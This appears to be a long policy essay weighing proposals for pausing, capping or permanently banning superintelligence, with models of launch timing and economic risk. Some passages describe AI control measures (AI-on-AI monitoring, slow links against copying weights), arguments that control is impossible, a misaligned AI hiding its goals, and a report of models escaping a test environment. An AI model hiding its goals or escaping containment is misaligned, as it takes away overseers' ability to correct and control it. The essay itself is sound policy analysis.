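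Plan A is a conditional halt, and the year in its name is a guess. In Kokotajlo and Rodriguez's interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, discusses a pause that can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. It would not feel much like a halt to the people living through it, because the economy roughly doubles every year and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend" funded by this growth.

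Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the countries don't stop in 2029 and take as long as they like. His main worry is that the agreement would collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. He also worries about hidden chips. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing ones, and that a government that hid the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them. Training also gets cheaper, until a university's computers can do what once took a city-sized data centre. Meanwhile, the world stays exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that the countries have a decade or two to get what they want out of the deal.

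The project wants to spend that time at the level of top human experts because it thinks such AI would be capable enough to do alignment research but weak enough to contain. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade. He says a billion AIs thinking 100 times as fast as humans might do it in a few years, provided they are honest. Because they might not be, the plan would keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they do. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

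Kokotajlo also explains why all this takes years. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. A clever AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to, and by then it would be too late to fix the failure. Developers may also lose time by having to abandon training runs and start again with a different design, perhaps several times.

### Why the plans stop at different points

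| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When capabilities stop rising | At once | Around 2035 |
| Limit | Training runs of 10^24 FLOP, below some runs of 2025 | AI at the level of top human experts |
| Frontier research | Governments ban it | Companies publish it, and governments can object |
| Who does the alignment research | People, with the help of existing AI | Mostly AIs |
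| Expected length | Potentially decades | About five years at the final level |

The AI Futures Project also describes a full stop, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the project's advice to prefer Plan S if you expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use for it, and to prefer Plan A if you expect the deal to be fragile and the AI to be helpful and safe. The project thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about ten years. In the comments under the project's announcement, one of the plan's authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

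Stopping late leaves very little room for error. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months. Plan A would keep the world at the top-expert level for five years, and if a government broke the deal in that period, others might have little time to respond. A government that broke an early halt would be much further from superintelligence.

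Plan A also lets the world keep building data centres. Kokotajlo acknowledges that if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times the compute, a much larger version of the overhang problem. He proposes putting each country's new data centres within its rival's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that they can be destroyed without a war. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a warning from another researcher, Tom Davidson, that the extra compute could turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. The reviewer replies that people would know more about alignment by then, which would lower the risk, but finds it hard to judge whether the destruction scheme would work. The scheme seems difficult to carry out when the two governments have just stopped trusting each other.

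The early halt may slow down the research it is meant to make time for. In *New report*, a discussion of Scher and colleagues' draft, one critic objected that the proposal substantially slows safety work on current kinds of AI, and so lacks a good exit plan. If Kokotajlo is right that people would need more than a decade by themselves, an early halt would have to last beyond the point when he expects hidden chips to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues hope that their research restrictions would keep hidden chips from becoming more useful each year, but this helps only if governments can enforce them.

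Plan A has a similar difficulty if alignment remains unsolved in 2040. Governments are then supposed to extend the pause, but the reasons to hurry would remain. The hidden chips would still be running, and the agreement would be eleven years old. Alexander would solve this by giving aligned AIs control of things like nuclear weapons before anyone builds superintelligence, after which the world could safely wait until 2100 if necessary. But the pause would need extending because alignment was still unsolved, so there would be no trustworthy AIs to take that control.

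Nobody involved thinks Plan A is safe. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. Scher and colleagues call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, so they could hardly accept Kokotajlo's odds. Kokotajlo defends the plan on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. He thinks that under current conditions people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Plan A estimates only a 5% to 20% chance that it or something like it will happen.

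### A treaty with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who runs it, are more pessimistic still. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would be "of unlimited duration". A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it then works towards superintelligence, other countries may sabotage or bomb the facilities. Amending the main text requires every member's consent, so a single country could keep the ban in place.

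Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban, though this looks like one from the text alone. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a 2024 MIRI report as saying that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". The article, which is hostile to both men, complains that readers of the book would never guess this. The criticism is fair as to emphasis, but a person can consistently oppose building something now and hope to build it later.

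The treaty has no end date. Its notes explain that treaties commonly lack one and end anyway when a new treaty replaces them or members leave, as the United States did in 2019 when it left its 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union. The notes also call agreement on how AI development should eventually continue "an extra difficult step". Countries that disagree about that can still agree to stop racing. Deferring that question is a reasonable way to get signatures, but it leaves the restart to later governments, which may not want one.

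Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will use the halt to make humans more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the book's website, they call this the most promising of several paths that do not rely on AI, and recommend trying more than one. They argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so they would not pose a serious alignment problem and might be able to solve the one posed by AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes the idea as "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", which makes it sound more like a fixed plan than it is.

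The Plan A author who spoke well of Plan S is sceptical of enhancement. In the same comments, this author pointed out that enhanced people might race to superintelligence too, and get there faster because they are smarter. Making the whole population much more intelligent would also almost certainly take more than 30 years, and probably more than 60. A small group could be ready sooner, but if the enhancement is genetic, the children would have to grow up first. Even if doctors could start today, the first children would not be doing research until about 2050.

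### People who would not live to see the end

A halt that ends in 2050 is permanent for anyone who dies before then. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He points out that 170,000 people die every day, from disease, ageing and other causes that a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 1.9 billion over 30 years, and most of those people are alive now.

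Whether a person should accept the wait depends on how much safer it makes superintelligence. Suppose that someone mainly wants to be alive after superintelligence has arrived safely. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, *q* the risk after the halt, and *s* this person's chance of living through the halt. Waiting is better when

*s* × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

The table gives the smallest *s* that makes waiting worthwhile for some invented risks.

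| Risk now (*p*) | Risk after the halt (*q*) | Chance of living through the halt must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |

In a rich country, a 20-year-old has about a 95% chance of living another 30 years, and so should prefer to wait in all three cases. A 60-year-old has perhaps a one-in-four chance and should wait only in the first. An 85-year-old has almost none. (The formula leaves out the ordinary years of life that an early catastrophe would take away. Including them would make waiting look somewhat better, especially for people who expect the catastrophe to be likely.)

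Yudkowsky and Soares are in the top row, or above it. If superintelligence built with present methods means almost certain death, then building it now would kill the people who are going to die during the halt even sooner, along with their children. On this view the old and the sick lose almost nothing from the halt, because they never had a real chance of being cured by superintelligence.

This answer depends on the estimate of the risk. Scher and colleagues say that a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt, but at 10% many people now alive would lose by waiting. Someone who accepts that figure and still wants a long halt has to appeal to the interests of people who do not exist yet. On the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, a delay of a few decades is a very large loss. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the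 future, extinction would be such a great loss that even a small reduction in the risk could justify the delay.

The AI Futures Project's plan would reduce what people lose by waiting. Alexander expects AI at the level of top human experts to produce cures for cancer by 2035, and thinks people will probably have conquered ageing long before 2100. If he is right, many of the people Bostrom worries about would survive the pause. Under an early halt, doctors would have only today's models and whatever specialised systems the rules allowed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and accept that loss.

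## A permanent ban

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, hope that people will build superintelligence one day. Others think that perhaps nobody should ever build it. They give four reasons: nobody could control such a system, nothing could justify the risk to the people who would bear it, people would stop running their own affairs even if the system were safe, and nobody has the authority to decide for everyone. Writers tend not to separate these reasons, but most of the four support a ban only until something changes.

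### Giving up a technology

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early call for this kind of restraint. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. The products of these technologies could also copy themselves, so a single mistake could multiply.

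If the danger comes from knowledge, people have to restrict knowledge. A news report on the website of the policy institute IATP quotes Joy's proposal of "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the US decision to give up biological weapons. To make the policy verifiable, he wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics, which seems a weak safeguard against something a handful of people could misuse.

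Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, opposed relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. A founder of the magazine Extropy called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" in a reply to Joy titled *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*.

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes an indefinite limit on the computation used to train a neural network, and another on how fast the network runs. Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. A government can restrict compute by counting chips, which is easier than policing ideas. Aguirre leaves the exact limits open but places the "Gate" just beyond GPT-4, which took about 10^25 FLOP to train. He writes that humanity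 should not go through it now, and "perhaps not ever."

Aguirre would let an international agency raise the limit, ideally once someone could prove that a more capable system was safe. He wrote that if people decide to go further after a global discussion, "that option is always open to us". Finke nonetheless classes the proposal as a ban with no exit.

### If nobody can control it

The best reason for a permanent ban would be a proof that AI cannot be controlled. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the evidence points that way. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but that nobody has done this for AI control. He concludes that the problem is unsolvable. In his view, developers might achieve "Safer AI" but never completely safe AI, and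 partial safety is worthless when the possible harm is human extinction.

Part of the difficulty is defining control. Nobody wants a machine that follows every order exactly, because orders conflict, language is ambiguous, and following an order to the letter can be disastrous. A machine that refuses bad orders avoids some of these problems, but people no longer fully control it. Aguirre similarly argues that a machine cannot be both totally obedient and totally benevolent, because humans are not totally benevolent.

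Aguirre also appeals to a principle from control theory, Ashby's law of requisite variety, in *Keep the Future Human*, a longer version of his 2025 essay. Roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways of behaving. He argues that a person could therefore no more control a superintelligence than a fern could run General Motors. Aguirre thinks this "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. He still hopes that some very different design might be provably safe.

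These arguments are not a proof. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Yampolskiy also writes that "we currently don't know the status of the AI control problem", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Solving that case would probably solve the easier ones, but failing to solve it wouldn't show that they are unsolvable. Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully control some narrow AI, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

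Much also depends on how good control has to be. Suppose a superintelligence has a constant 0.1% chance each year of escaping control. The chance that it escapes within *t* years is

1 − 0.999^*t*

which is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. On this assumption even excellent control eventually fails. But if the yearly risk halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%. An argument for banning superintelligence for all time therefore needs a reason why the risk could not keep falling. Self-improvement might be one, since the system would get better faster than the people controlling it. If the trouble is only that nobody has found a method yet, the ban should last until somebody does.

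### A risk that nobody agreed to

One objection to accepting even a 2% risk is that developers would be imposing it on billions of people who never agreed to it, could not avoid it, and could not be compensated if it killed them. Yampolskiy takes the strictest version of this position by rejecting partial safety. Aguirre adds that the gamble is unnecessary, because almost everyone can still have the benefits if we wait until superintelligence is safe, whereas rushing might end everything. His "almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die during the wait, and a ban also has to be justifiable to them.

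Taken strictly, the objection would also forbid every power station and airport, since each exposes some people to a small risk of death that they never accepted. Extinction is different because it would affect everyone at once, along with all later generations, and leave nobody to correct the mistake. That is a good reason to demand a far lower risk than people tolerate from aviation. But if some level of risk is acceptable, the ban could in principle end once the risk fell to that level. The objection therefore supports a permanent ban only if the risk can never fall that far, which depends on the claim that control is impossible.

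### If the machine does what people want

Joy's essay quotes a passage about machines that never rebel. He had found it persuasive when he read it in a book by Kurzweil, then turned the page and learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered him criminally insane but thought the argument deserved an answer.

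In the passage, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Society grows more complex until no human could make the decisions, and by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If humans keep control, a small elite holds it and no longer needs anyone else's work. Even a kind elite would look after the rest of humanity much as people look after domestic animals.

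Aguirre describes how competition would speed this up. A chief executive whose rivals take advice from AI has to take it too. The advice keeps proving good, until the executive's job is just to click "yes". Nobody has seized power, but an executive who took it back would lose to every competitor who didn't. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* makes the stronger claim that creating superintelligent agents, "even aligned ones", would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe. Its author values human autonomy and sees no place for it in the futures that other people describe.

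Better alignment does not weaken this argument, because people have more reason to hand things over to AI systems when those systems are more trustworthy. This makes it the best of the four arguments for a permanent ban.

It is also the most open to disagreement about values. When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This hardly answers Kaczynski, who had predicted that people would adjust in this way. A better reply is that people already depend on markets and legal systems that no individual controls or understands, yet most still feel they run their own lives. An aligned superintelligence might also leave important decisions to people if they wanted that, but they would then be free only as long as the machine allowed it. Some people would find that intolerable and others would not care,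 and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the disagreement.

### Who may decide for everyone

Aguirre thinks war could break out if a company built a superintelligence that was perfectly loyal to it. Other governments, some with nuclear weapons, would see the system as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. He argues that no institution today could hold such a system without inviting attack. He also objects that most people have no part in the decision to build superintelligence, which a few technology companies are making for them.

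This reason for a ban lasts only as long as the institutions are missing. Aguirre mentions proposals for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and if governments created one that people accepted, the objection would be much weaker. Requiring the consent of every living person would make the objection permanent, since nobody will ever obtain it, but it would also mean that nobody has the authority to impose a ban.

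On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the full text, in which the question of authority is prominent. The signatories, who work on digital rights, labour, the environment and other causes, reject voluntary commitments and deny that "a handful of private companies" may decide how much danger the public should accept.

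The signatories want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately. Companies would also have to stop deploying it, which most proposals for a halt do not require. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, but they give no threshold, so it is unclear how many of today's models the ban would cover.

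Still, this is a conditional halt. The moratorium would remain "until five conditions are met":

- Independent assessors certify models before release, and the models have working means of containment and shutdown.
- Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and their executives can face criminal liability.
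- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control.
- Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The fourth condition is a narrower ban, within the moratorium, on recursive self-improvement that could escape containment. This ban would stay in force after the moratorium ended. But it applies only to what nobody can reliably control, so it would stop covering a system once somebody learned to control it. Parliaments could meet many of the conditions by passing laws, without anyone solving alignment in general.

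News reports often blur this distinction. Reuters' headline *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) describes the Future of Life Institute's conditional Statement simply as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, said the Statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

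### What a narrower ban would leave free

A ban on all frontier training would stop every model that beats the current best, including one that was only better at translation. A ban on superintelligence could allow much of that work. Aguirre has moved from a position close to the broader ban towards the narrower one. The 2025 version of his proposal starts with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-4 and more than any developer had used at the time.

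Below the cap, Aguirre would rely mostly on regulation and legal liability. He is most worried about systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful, and some executives could face criminal charges. A system that lacked one of the three properties could qualify for lighter rules. For example, AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is capable but narrow. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI".

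Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under a ban. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is very useful to biologists, was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the models of 2023 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without any larger models. Workers might even be better off. Aguirre cites economic modelling in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse when it replaces workers entirely.

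His 2023 essay sorts the hopes that people have for superhuman AI:

| What people hope for | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|
| Cures for most diseases, an end to ageing, fusion power | Clearly good, and perhaps achievable with permitted AI, but more slowly |
| Human genetic upgrades, molecular manufacturing, mind uploading, exotic physics | Huge benefits and immense risks, with no rules or institutions to manage them |
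| Superhuman advice, planning and coordination | In practice, machines telling people what to do |

Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he doesn't estimate how much longer. His case is strong if narrow tools delay a cure for cancer by five years, but with a fifty-year delay, most of today's patients would lose everything that a faster route might have given them.

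The boundary is also hard to draw. Driving is a narrow task, but an AI needs broad knowledge of the world to do it reliably. Greatly increasing a system's capability, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two, and developers may find it easy to turn a very capable question-answering system into an agent. A narrow system can be dangerous too, and Aguirre suggests tighter rules for an AI that is an expert only in viruses. He would like developers to build powerful systems out of limited parts that communicate in human language, so that people can audit them. But he acknowledges that enough limited parts, connected in the right way, might form the superhuman system he wants to prevent.

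A permanent cap on training compute could also become ineffective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for frontier AI fell 2.5-fold each year, the rate Aguirre cites from a study of image recognition, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need only about 10^19 after 20 years. A top gaming graphics card from 2023 could perform that in under ten hours. To maintain the ban, governments would then have to restrict ideas, as Joy had proposed.

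### Binding people who will know more

The main objection to a permanent ban is that people in the 2020s, who understand the subject poorly, would be deciding for later generations who will know more. By 2100, for example, somebody may have a proof that a particular design is safe. Permanent stagnation might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

Aguirre replies that building superintelligence would also constrain later generations, and more than a ban would, because people can lift a ban but probably can't undo a superintelligence. If it went badly, later generations would have no choices left, or would never exist. Even if it went well, they would be born into a world where humans had already given up control.

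This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to build superintelligence now, but it holds only if later generations can actually lift the ban. Finke points out that international law leaves some room for this. Under the Vienna Convention, the main agreement on how treaties work, a treaty with no exit clause can still end if all its parties consent. In narrow circumstances, a party can also leave because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. But Finke warns that a treaty without an exit might stay in force after the risks were gone.

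Someone whose main concern is human agency might want the ban to be hard to lift. On that view, new knowledge about safety is irrelevant, and the danger is that a later generation will give in to the temptation to lift it. To defend such a ban, its supporters would have to claim the right to decide for people not yet born, even though they deny AI companies any such right over people alive now.

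## Continuing, and the benefits a halt would forgo

People who want frontier training to continue argue that a halt would also lead to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* says that people should judge AI with the same tools they use for housing or medical policy, and denies that the possibility of extinction makes AI a special case.

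Bostrom's 2026 paper responding to Yudkowsky and Soares contains the most detailed version of the argument. As Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead!*, the paper shocked readers who had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. Most of its models of the best date to launch superintelligence favour moving fast, but many also favour a short pause.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

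Bostrom thinks it is wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as critics of the AI companies sometimes do, because doing without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares humanity to a patient considering an operation for severe heart disease, which represents the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. The operation could kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk on any given day is small but adds up, and the patient has perhaps several months to live. Waiting for a better surgeon may be sensible, though the disease might kill the patient first.

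His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, and people who always faced that risk would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

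(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The limit is high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still more than three times the risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

### How long to wait

Hardly anyone wants to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. He assumes that research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is then

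t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where

- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today;
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%;
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%;
- r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105;
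- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the result is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

During each year of waiting, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but research makes the launch safer. Waiting pays as long as the gain in safety outweighs the deaths, which is until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). For a starting risk of 50%, this gives:

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
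|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. At 1% a year, ten years of research would only bring the risk down from 50% to about 45%, while more than a fifth of the people waiting would die. At 90% a year, the risk is down to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so there is little left to wait for. The longest delays lie in between, but with a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress makes it worth waiting more than ten years. (The date does not recede as time passes. Someone who repeats the sum a year later starts from a lower risk and gets a delay that is one year shorter.)

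The same formula gives a longer delay for people who think that a superintelligence built now would almost certainly kill everyone. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the delay is about 31 years, close to the decades that Scher and colleagues expect. But people would then launch a superintelligence that still had a 69% chance of killing them all, because by then waiting longer would lose more years of life than it saved.

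### Discounting, caution and the worst-off

These figures give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year. This makes centuries of extra life worth much less, so people have less reason to gamble for them. He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, which is a reason to launch sooner. Finally, he allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if losing meant immediate death, and he takes a typical level of risk aversion from health economics research.

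The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50%, adding one assumption at a time. Delays are in years.

| Fall in risk each year | Basic formula | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after launch | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 29 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Bostrom concludes that these adjustments change the launch dates but not the basic result that long waits are rarely best. That is a fair reading of the lower three rows. In the top row, however, a standard discount rate changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and assuming a better life after the launch changes it back. That row applies to people who expect alignment to be very hard, so the models give them little guidance on how long to wait.

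Averages also hide conflicts between people. The old should want an earlier launch in their own interest, and so should the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. Many theories of social welfare give extra weight to the worst-off, which Bostrom argues would make the best launch date earlier.

Bostrom rejects one argument for waiting longer, which holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young would have the stronger claim, because an early catastrophe could take away years that the old have already had. He thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and many old people want them even so. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

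### Hurry first, pause later

The models so far assume that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more realistic version has two periods, one before developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he deliberately defines loosely) and one between having it and deploying it widely. In the first, researchers can only study weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, run it with safeguards and use it to help with the research. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, back at its earlier pace for several years, and very slow after that.

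A short pause at that point would achieve most of the gains. In the basic formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 1% if research removes 90% of it each year, or to 32% if research removes only 5% a year. So it is best to wait while research is reducing the risk quickly and launch soon after that progress slows. Across a wide range of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

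If people can also choose how fast to develop AGI, they should often hurry, because they then reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would take five years at the normal pace, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

He also models a pause whose length depends on tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous one keeps failing. Developers who act on the results launch early if the system passes repeatedly, and otherwise keep working on it. Unless the system started out very risky, they typically launch within a year or two. This is a conditional halt on deployment rather than training.

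The case for pausing late depends on a burst of safety progress, which Bostrom finds plausible but cannot yet measure. It also depends on developers being able to contain a finished AGI safely while they study it. Anthropic's models have already got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems, so the gap between building a system and deploying it may protect people less than models of pause timing assume.

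### How a pause could backfire

In all these models, somebody simply picks the date. Real governments would have to use laws and treaties, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some of them overlap:

- A pause could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse a later one. If governments ignore the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility.
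- Badly written rules could add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks.
- Development could move underground, to less scrupulous companies or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would move it into the military, where the public sees less of it.
- Calls for a pause could persuade governments that AI is a strategic prize. After an agreement, some might cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.
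- A pause could cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over what there is.
- Some campaigners could become violent and the public could become polarised, while AI companies join forces to play down the risks.
- The world would be exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced, including misuse of the AI that already exists.
- The pause could create an overhang, or last until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model.
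- The apparatus that enforces a pause could push the world towards totalitarian government, and the pause itself could harden into a permanent ban.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these, which makes the list hard to weigh against a risk of extinction. Some items are also out of date. A pause in 2023 might well have seemed pointless afterwards, but a pause today is less likely to, now that AI agents do so much of the work at the leading companies. He acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

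The dangers of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay was a small pause of this kind. But leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, though it can also more easily last too long. An international prohibition leaves fewer places where development can continue, but if it works, it also leaves nowhere for development to restart. If the United States and China are level, Bostrom sees some room for a short joint suspension of large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

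### How much risk growth is worth

While Bostrom counts years of life, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024). In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Jones shows that people should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. The multiple rises as people get richer because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying.

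How fast the multiple rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The multiple then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature.

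In Jones's second model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the start and may also lengthen lives. The table gives the largest such risk worth taking. "Death rate halved" means that average lifespan doubles from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
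| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, money can buy only a limited amount of wellbeing, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk. Jones prefers these values, as do many economists. Additional years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and a person can weigh the years that medicine would add directly against those that extinction would take away. On these assumptions, the case for continuing depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

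If AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving the distant future more weight lowers the risk that Jones finds acceptable. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, the limit falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

This result depends on the choice being now or never. If people could use the same AI fifty years later at much lower risk, nearly all of those later generations would still get their longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while research lowers the risk. Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds pauses to the model, and in a corrected version of its code from August 2025, pausing is best in some cases. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also deals with timing. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of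 a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the value that US government agencies put on a life, around $10 million. At that rate, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The right amount to spend on AI safety also depends on how much of the risk money can remove, which nobody knows, so Jones tried a wide range of assumptions. Even with no weight on future generations, it was worth spending at least 1% of national output every year in most cases, and the best amount averaged above 8%.

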